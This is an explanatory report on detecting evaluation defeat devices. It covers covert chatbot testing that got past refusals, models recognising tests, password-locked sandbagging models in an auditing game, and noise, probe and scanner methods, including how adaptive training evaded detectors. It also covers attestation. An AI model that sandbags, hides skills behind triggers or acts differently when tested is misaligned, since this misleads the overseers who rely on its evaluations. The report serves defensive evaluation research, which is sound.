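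All four services produced a usable plan in less than 12 hours. Two described a car bomb, and the other two described attacks on the grid, one by drone and one with firearms. Each also suggested specific targets. GAO judged the plans viable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

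CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had published a similar exercise in March. They opened accounts in the names of 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots, eight of which helped plan violent attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

Both exercises tested safeguards, but neither looked for a defeat device or compared its results with how the same models behaved in an official evaluation. They do show that a public body or a campaign group can test the real product without an agreement, a special API or advance notice. The results are also hard for a developer to explain away, because a model that succeeds at a task has proved it is able to do it.

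A failure through an ordinary account means much less, because the public product refuses dangerous requests. All four services denied GAO's requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, though GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company classified the more than 300 prompts it had received from GAO and found that about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. In an official test, by contrast, the developer may have turned the safeguards off. The comparison is therefore useful only when the ordinary account does better than the official test, a difference the developer would need to explain. If the ordinary account does worse, the safeguards may be the whole reason.

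Safeguards can also help a developer pick out testers, much as Uber's Greyball tool picked out city officials. A covert tester who asks for weapons designs and tries to evade refusals behaves like a dangerous customer, so the developer's monitoring is likely to flag the account even if it can't identify the owner. A dishonest developer could then quietly give that account a weaker model.

Terms of service make covert testing riskier for people outside government. Developers commonly forbid customers from asking for help with weapons or bypassing safeguards, so a covert tester may have to break the contract. GAO was acting on a senator's request, but a small research group could lose its accounts or face a legal threat. It could also lose any access it has under a testing agreement with the same developer. Laws that protect good-faith testing would help, as would evaluation contracts that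 permit some undisclosed accounts.

Cost limits what covert testers can do, because long tasks with software tools are much more expensive than conversations with a chatbot. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network costs $1,000, and a hundred attempts cost $100,000. Spending that much would also make a new account conspicuous.

A covert test becomes harder to repeat once it is public. According to FedScoop, GAO discussed its prompts with at least one of the companies, and all four said their products had improved since the tests. Discussing prompts with developers is good practice when the aim is to fix safeguards. An evaluator looking for a defeat device should keep some of its accounts and questions secret after publishing, because the developer could otherwise update the device to recognise them.

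### Models that recognise tests themselves

So far, recognising a test has required the developer's software or staff, but models can increasingly do it themselves. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Li and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and software tasks, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about whether it came from a test. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

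The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best. In an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which models act through software tools, a kind of task that dangerous-capability evaluations increasingly use. Both studies asked models directly, so the results show that models can recognise a test but not how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

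In some settings, models often remark without prompting that they are being tested. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Claude 4.5 Opus showed awareness of being tested nearly 80% of the time, and Chinese models had risen within months from almost none to near the American level (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports 60% for Kimi K2.6. These figures are only minimums, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because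 the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

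A developer that wants a defeat device doesn't need this argument to be settled, because it can train its model to behave differently when it recognises a test. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this. A developer could likewise fine-tune its model to do badly on hacking tasks whenever they look like an evaluation. WordMill, which trained its model to fail one known benchmark, would no longer need to know the questions, because the model's general sense of what a test looks like would cover new ones too.

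Such a trigger might recognise 80% of tests and wrongly flag 20% of ordinary requests, which is roughly what a score in the high 0.80s allows. A developer could not accept that error rate if the device degraded all answers, but might accept it if the device affected only dangerous skills. The developer's software could also reduce the errors by pooling evidence from each account. If it waits for eleven requests and goes by the majority, and the errors are independent, it identifies about 99% of testers and wrongly flags about 1% of customers. Evaluators would therefore do better to spread their probes thinly over many accounts.

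The developer can also blame training for a trigger that it installed, because the model's outputs look the same in both cases. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by keeping the text of a task identical and changing only the account. A consistent difference in the outputs might still come from an openly declared safeguard, but it cannot come from the model's reaction to the wording.

Hidden check queries remain useful against a model that recognises tests, but the evaluator needs more of them. In the earlier example, where the developer's system altered 40 of 400 answers, 20 check queries detected the tampering about 88% of the time. If the model recognises four-fifths of the check queries and the system answers those honestly, q falls from 1 to 0.2 and the detection rate falls to 33%. With 100 check queries, the detection rate rises back to 87%.

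## Using weight access to find or remove hidden behaviour

An evaluator that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to disguise its tests from the developer, who never sees them. The developer also can't identify the evaluator by its account or route its questions to a weaker model. A defeat device can then work only if it is built into the weights and responds to the text of the prompt.

Weight access also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on correct answers, read the activations (the numbers each layer produces while processing a prompt), add random noise to the weights, or compare the model with another version, none of which queries allow. Researchers have tried all of these on models with hidden behaviour, and fine-tuning has worked best so far.

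### The argument over sharing weights

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on queries alone, as far as the public knew. An auditor who can only query a model can show that it misbehaves by finding an input that makes it do so, but can't show that no such input exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

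An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to search for a prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour. People found some of the best attacks on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by computing gradients on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed one. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may trigger a hidden behaviour even if nobody can guess the right prompt. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see code, training data and internal test results as well, partly because a developer can take weeks or months to find good fine-tuning settings.

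Google took the opposite view while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Queries work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also describes their results as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the service treats the auditor like any other user, so the guarantee can't reassure anyone who suspects a defeat device.

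The main objection to sharing weights is that they might leak. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and a rival could learn trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of precaution:

- **Technical:** The auditor sends its procedures to the developer's computers, which run them and return the results without letting the auditor copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Some results would still allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes over particular requests.
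- **Physical:** The auditor works in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Legal:** Confidentiality terms and conflict-of-interest rules bind the auditor, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

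These precautions protect the developer from the evaluator, but they can make it easier for a dishonest developer to deceive the evaluator. If the developer's computers carry out every operation, as with fine-tuning through an API, the developer could use a different model or return made-up activations. A secure room has the same weakness unless the evaluator can check what the machines there are running. The experiments below all assume that the evaluator has the model's real weights.

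### An auditing game with five models

The most thorough test of what evaluators can do with weights is the contest Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025. One team of three or four people built five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team of the same size had to identify which models sandbagged and on which tasks. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

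The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar did this on many tasks, while Oak did it only on capture-the-flag tasks. The three honest models had other origins. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. An honest model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from. The builders were allowed to give any model harmless quirks that looked suspicious, but not to train a model to evade tools that read its internals.

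The evaluators received the weights, the test transcripts, and a weaker model they knew to be honest. They had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then 80 more in which they could train them. To win, they had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%. A referee also had to rate the clarity of their evidence against each accused model at least 4 out of 7.

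| Model | What it was | Evaluators' probability, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the evaluators wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the evaluators probably exaggerated their probabilities because the rules rewarded high ones, but most of the accusations were still wrong.

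In the first phase, the evaluators relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, although they had the weights. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weak model. Yew was a copy of the evaluators' own honest reference model, padded with non-functional layers to make it look bigger. The evaluators expected a model of that size to do better, so when it repeated failed commands, they took this as a sign of sandbagging. Changing the prompt raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's.

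The evaluators had done better in a 40-hour practice round with simpler models, catching one of the two sandbagging models and accusing no honest ones. Much of the reason they did worse later was that the builders deliberately tried to mislead them.

Asking a model whether it sandbags also doesn't reliably show whether it does. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to the game's models and to several ordinary ones. The unmodified Llama 3.3 70B wrongly indicated that it sandbagged on three questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Three other ordinary models, from Google and OpenAI, answered every question correctly.

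### Why removing underperformance is easier than proving it

In the second phase, the evaluators fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tasks, so the evaluators changed their minds about it. They ran out of time before training Yew or training any model on a capture-the-flag solution. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on one such solution raised its score by about 35 points. Training on a single solution restored both sandbaggers to full performance on every task where they had been underperforming.

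Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and so did the evaluators' reference model on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always made the same moves and the demonstration showed how to beat it.

The gain g that an evaluator observes therefore has two parts:

g = h + u

where h is skill the model was hiding and u is ordinary improvement from the training. An evaluator can't see either part separately. Baobab had h = 0 and u = 10 on the science questions. Oak's password raised its score by 13 points, so about 13 of its 35-point gain was hidden skill and the other 22 came from the training. A 10-point gain could come from an honest model like Baobab or from a sandbagger hiding most of that amount.

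A decision about safeguards doesn't depend on how g divides between h and u. If a model scores above the danger threshold T after cheap training, then C(M) ≥ T, because an attacker with the weights could do the same training. To remove underperformance, the evaluator only has to bring every model up to its full ability, and it does no harm if honest models improve too. The evaluator doesn't have to show that an honest model would have improved less, as it would to prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task itself to remove any sandbagging, without first checking whether there is any.

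Training may have to cover the task being tested, however. Training Oak on other subjects barely changed its capture-the-flag score, although training Cedar on one science solution raised its score by 17 points. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had unlocked some sandbagging models in earlier research, didn't help with either model. An evaluator testing a model's ability to design pathogens may therefore need a good answer to a pathogen-design question to train it on.

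The training also has to take place under test conditions. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small models to fail mathematics problems only when the prompt contained a marker indicating an external audit. They then fine-tuned one of these models, a three-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, on 50 correct solutions without the marker. Its accuracy with the marker present fell from 4% to 1%. The model already solved the problems when the marker was absent, so the training probably had nothing to correct. Evaluators should therefore build their training examples from the exact prompts of the official test, including any system prompt and formatting, in case one of these is the trigger.

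### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights normally make it worse. If a model is sandbagging, though, they may damage whatever holds its score down before they damage the skill itself, and the score will rise. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this into a test. They added Gaussian noise to the weights in about 100 steps of increasing strength, repeated this with five different random draws, and calculated

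φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. An honest model should have a φ close to 1. The evaluator needs no demonstrations of good answers, and only needs permission to change the weights, without seeing their values.

The table gives some of their results. The tasks are school science questions, grade-school mathematics and WMDP, the benchmark on weapons knowledge.

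| Model and task | Why it underperformed | φ when honest | φ when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium, science | Told to fail | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Told to fail | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | Read that a high score would prevent its deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

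With the right noise, Mistral Large's score on 30 problems rose from 67% to 100%, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the threat to its deployment. A simple classifier using only φ distinguished sandbagging models from honest ones with 96% accuracy, including models it was not trained on.

φ can be high even when the noise hasn't revealed a skill. On a four-option test, a model that avoids the right answers might score 2.5%. If noise only scrambled its choices, the model would score about 25% by chance, and φ would be 10. A sandbagger that imitates a weaker model starts from a more plausible score, so φ can't rise as much.

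Noise was much less informative in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards and found an average φ of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on the others. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tasks, but its score often rose under noise even when the researchers had supplied the password, so a rise wasn't a reliable sign of sandbagging. Tice and colleagues had warned that the effect might weaken on harder tasks, where noise could easily break the skill too.

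Cost is another problem, because five draws at each of 100 strengths require 500 runs of the whole evaluation. At the price assumed earlier for network attacks, $100,000 per run of a hundred attempts, the 500 runs would cost $50 million.

### Probes that read activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. For an activation list h, it calculates

score = w · h + b

where training chooses the numbers w and b so that one kind of example scores high and another scores low. The evaluators in the auditing game trained probes on statements that a model had processed after an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. They hoped the probes would also give high scores when the model was deliberately answering badly.

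These probes were probably the best tool the evaluators had in the first phase. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The evaluators didn't trust the result enough to act on it, and they had some reason for doubt, since the harmless quirks in Baobab and Oak produced many false alarms. Maple also looked suspicious compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. The probes never worked on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password.

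Soopal and colleagues found a more basic problem. They trained a probe to tell a sandbagging model from the base model it was fine-tuned from, and it separated the two perfectly. But it also flagged as sandbagging 99% of the examples from each of two models they had fine-tuned harmlessly. The probe was detecting fine-tuning, which every commercial model has been through.

A fairer comparison uses an honest model with nearly the same training. A probe trained on one such pair of models worked well on that pair but often failed on others. The researchers had decided in advance that a useful probe should succeed on at least four of five unseen pairs. Theirs succeeded on one, or on two when they trained it with a wider range of honest models.

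Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which split activations into components that people can label. Some of Cedar's most active components had labels about errors and hedging. But the most active component in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing in the tests. An evaluator who saw only that result could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had hidden behaviour.

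The same tool is more useful once somebody knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some components distinguished prompts with the phrase from those without it almost perfectly. Switching off some components stopped the language change, but these were not always the ones that detected the phrase. An investigator who has already found the trigger could use this to trace how the backdoor works.

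### Scanners that search for the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that looks for an unknown trigger without needing a clean version of the model. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, including the ones that taught them a backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

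1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then lets it write. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, and some of the output repeats training examples.
2. It collects strings that appear often in the output.
3. It adds each candidate x to a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, which is low if x behaves like a trigger.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

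The loss combines three signs:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger because the model handles it almost separately. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, and a trigger tends to lower it. D is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts.

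The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase when triggered, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it was enough to activate many of the backdoors.

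The scanner might need changes to find a password that unlocks a skill, because competent answers aren't necessarily more predictable than weak ones. But the last step could be as simple as running the danger test with each of the ten candidate passwords. A large jump in genuine successes would show that the model had the skill and that the password unlocked it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers and did not test the scanner against builders who try to evade it. Memorisation also varies. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak traces of memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models.

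Their method compares the suspect model with a public model, which needn't be the one the suspect was built from. They fine-tune the public model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches it the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. When the researchers ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference, the groups related to the triggers ranked far higher than expected by chance. They had added a few of these groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A meaningless password would have fewer related prompts than a topic. They also report that a developer who trained a model to evade the method could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

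Two papers from November 2026 look for traces of hidden behaviour in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token. The raw scores are of little use because two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each token's score exceeds its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

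In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a script writes a one-page summary of how an update changed a model's weights, and a language model reviewer compares it with a description of what the update was supposed to do. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Running the models worked better. When the reviewer was instead shown how the update had changed the model's predictions on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

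| Scanner | Weights in the tested models | Needs a clean base model? | Against builders who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion | No | Not tested |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Mostly about 7 billion | No, but needs a clean public model | Held up against one attack |
| Khilar | About 360 million | Yes, and about five clean fine-tunes | Failed |
| Bulut | 270 million, with a small check at 1 billion | Yes, and clean fine-tunes | Not tested |

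Low detection rates can also result from how researchers score a method. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning in a model with 360 million weights. The best component caught 25% of triggered prompts with no false alarms. This was the highest rate possible, because Kumar counted each component as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The comparison required the base model and a known trigger.

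The need for a clean base model is a serious obstacle when the suspect is a frontier developer. A company that buys a fine-tuned version of a public model already has the original, but an outside evaluator would have to ask the developer for an earlier version of its model. A dishonest developer could supply one that already contained the lock, and comparing the two versions would then not reveal it.

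The other obstacle is that a developer could test a backdoor against any published scanner and adapt it to avoid detection. Khilar penalised a model during training for showing the telltale statistic. The scanner then never identified the trigger, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Soopal and colleagues similarly trained a model to evade a detector that compared the wording of answers with and without the audit marker. The detector initially scored 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). After the researchers revised the training examples and retrained the model twice, the detector scored 0.56, although the marker still lowered accuracy by about 40 points. Each retraining took minutes. Even a perfect scanner for today's backdoors would face the cryptographic limits on inspection described earlier.

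### Which access supports which claim

| Claim | Access that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this dangerous task | Queries | Little, if the success is genuine |
| The model stays below the threshold after training | A copy of the weights that the evaluator fine-tunes itself | The lock might resist that training, or the demonstrations might be poor |
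| The model's ability depends on a trigger | Queries if the evaluator knows the trigger, and weights to search for it | The search might miss it |
| The model contains no hidden ability | None of the methods tested so far | Inspection can miss a lock |
| The developer installed the trigger deliberately | Training data, code and internal records | The records might be incomplete |

Fine-tuning through the developer's own service gives weaker support for the claim about training. Noise and probes don't support any of these claims very well on their own, and are more useful for choosing where to focus fine-tuning. Noise occasionally provides stronger evidence, because a model that completes a hard task with noise added to its weights is still capable of the task.

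Casper and colleagues argue that an audit report should state the auditors' access and methods, because readers can't interpret the result otherwise. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, that would mean publishing the scores before and after fine-tuning and saying who did the fine-tuning. Even then, the scores would apply only to the copy of the weights that the developer handed over, and customers might be using a different model.

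## Attestation that the tested model is the deployed one

Attestation is signed evidence, from hardware or cryptography, that a particular model and program produced a particular result. In principle, it can let customers verify that the model answering them is the one that received the test score, without seeing its weights.

### Hashes, certificates and sealed processors

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight in a model file gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a model without revealing its weights.

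A customer can't compute the hash of the deployed model's weights, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. If the developer reports the hash, it could report the tested model's hash while running a different model. Something the developer can't tamper with has to compute the hash on the machine where the model runs.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor that can do this. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter the program inside, and it has a secret key for signing statements. The hardware maker issues a digital certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. Web browsers use similar certificates to check that they have reached a bank's real website.

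Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the enclave's statement as

σ = Sign( Hash(program), nonce )

The nonce is a random number that the person checking the enclave chooses each time, so that the developer can't reuse a statement from when it ran the right program. That person also verifies the signature and compares the program's hash with the one they expected.

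### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for audits in which the developer won't share its weights and the evaluator won't share its questions.

1. An enclave starts from a published program, creates a new encryption key, and signs a statement linking the key to the program.
2. The developer checks the statement, encrypts the model with the key and uploads it. The evaluator does the same with its questions and scoring code. Neither can read what the other uploaded.
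3. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and releases a single overall score.
4. It signs a record that ties the two hashes to the score and publishes the record in a public log.
5. To serve customers, a second enclave downloads the record and loads the model. It shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match.
6. Each customer receives, along with the answer, a signed statement containing the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

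WordMill, the fictional company that fine-tuned its model to fail a known benchmark, couldn't do that with questions it had never seen. But the enclave releases only one score, so the evaluator can't read the transcripts. The scoring code would have to count refusals and broken tasks separately, and it would miss any problem the evaluator hadn't anticipated.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the prototype with the same number of processor cores outside an enclave and with a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models.

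| | Enclave | No enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, which matches the column without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, one hacking attempt of 100 million tokens would take more than a year and a half.

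Most of the overhead came from using ordinary processors, and newer hardware largely avoids it. Nvidia now sells GPUs with a confidential mode that works as an enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU adds under 7% overhead for an 8B Llama model and close to zero for a 70B one.

### Testing a compressed copy

The prototype's enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Compression changes the hash, which would normally break the link to the original. They therefore compressed the model in another enclave, which signed a statement containing both hashes. This proves that the compressed model came from the full one, and they suggest that a provider could then deploy the full model based on the compressed model's test.

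That is risky for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because compression can lower the score. If the danger threshold were 55%, the full model in the table would exceed it at 58.9%, but the compressed one would pass as harmless at 51.4%. Some of this gap has other causes, including a different context size and answers the scoring code couldn't read. Without those answers, the compressed model scored 57.4%. Still, a developer that wanted a low score could compress the model harshly and get a genuine signature for the compressed version. The evaluator should test the version customers will use, or treat the compressed score as a lower bound.

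### What the signed record has to cover

In the earlier example, a model needs extra safeguards if it completes at least half of 100 hacking tasks. Suppose the developer has password-locked its model and put the password in the system prompt that accompanies customers' requests. The evaluator tests the model without a system prompt.

| | Evaluator's test | Customer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | a41f… | a41f… |
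| Hash of the system prompt | none | 92c7… |
| Tasks the model completes | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

If the signed records of the tested and deployed models cover only the weights, both records are accurate and match even when the system prompts differ. The difference shows up only if the records also include the system prompt. A password in the prompt could raise the score, but so could an ordinary instruction to keep trying after a failure.

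In Schnabl's protocol, the customer encrypts the prompt for the enclave, so the developer's other software can't add anything on the way. The enclave's program could still include a system prompt. That would change the program's hash, but somebody would have to compare the programs and understand the difference. Microsoft Azure's confidential service is more explicit. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

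Misuse filters, token limits and sampling settings can change a score too. A single hash of everything would be too strict, because evaluators sometimes get a model with weaker filters for good reasons. With a separate hash for each part, an evaluator could confirm that only the filters differed.

Routing is harder to cover because it happens before a request reaches an enclave. A developer could run the tested model in an enclave and send most customers to another machine. Customers can detect this by asking for a signed statement with each answer, but they have little reason to complain if the model they get is better than the one the evaluator tested, so the evaluator would need to make the check itself, from ordinary customer accounts.

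Each update also produces a new hash, and the old score doesn't automatically apply to the updated model. Systems already change while their model names stay the same, which causes confusion. Attestation would at least make every change visible, but someone would still have to decide which changes need a new test.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights W, which works like a hash but is built to hide them. For a prompt x, a random seed r and an answer y, it then proves that

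y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's computation. Anyone can check the proof without the weights or special hardware. The guarantee rests on mathematical assumptions, so the developer can't get around it by tampering with a machine.

In 2024 South and colleagues proposed using such proofs in evaluations to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score. Schnabl and colleagues rejected the approach as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured another 2024 system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

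Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion per token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU and hides the weights. By default, though, each proof checks only the model's single most likely next token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same input.

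Solberg's own system proves a whole reply, including the random choice of each token. Proving a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a 100-million-token hacking attempt would cost about $1,600. That might be acceptable for an official test, although a larger model would cost more.

A company is unlikely to pay 40 times its normal computing bill to prove that every answer came from the tested model, but it could do so for a random sample. If a tenth of the answers come from a different model, checking 50 answers at random will expose at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The customers already have their answers, so the developer can't change them.

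These proofs also require changing the model. Language models normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests a server handles at once. A proof needs exact results, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, this version's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions, and it scored 81.8% on MMLU instead of 83.2%. The proof applies to the product only if customers get this version too. Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 20,000 of them would leak a closed model.

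Song's design leaves the served model unchanged and checks randomly chosen parts of the computation, with a tolerance for rounding. The developer commits to hidden system prompts and sampling rules as well as weights, so the design would catch the swapped system prompt in the example above. Its first version does not cover separate filter models. Under the default settings, a developer could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens takes about 6.6 times as many samples. Song has so far demonstrated complete proofs only on small models. The proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

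### A trigger in the weights passes unchanged

Suppose attestation works perfectly and covers every part of the service. It then establishes that

M_test = M_use

where M is the whole system, including its prompts and filters. A defeat device in the weights needs only

M(x_test) ≠ M(x_use)

for inputs x that look like a test and inputs that look like ordinary use. Both lines can be true at once. If WordMill fine-tunes its model to fail anything that resembles an evaluation, the tested and deployed weights have the same hash, the hardware signs a genuine low score, and customers get the stronger behaviour from the same file. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit, because it shows that the developer ran the model correctly, trigger included.

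Attestation does reduce the number of places where a trigger can be hidden. Metadata triggers, one of Ferrara's five kinds, depend on software outside the weights, and an evaluator can look for that software in an attested program. A password in the system prompt also stops working if the test has to use the customers' prompt, because the password would unlock the same behavior during the test. That leaves triggers in the text that evaluators and customers write themselves, including its subject and style.

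Attestation also leaves a developer with fewer excuses when the model performs better through an ordinary account than in the official test. Matching records for the whole system rule out an update or a gradual rollout as the cause, so the evaluator can concentrate on the wording of the two sets of prompts.

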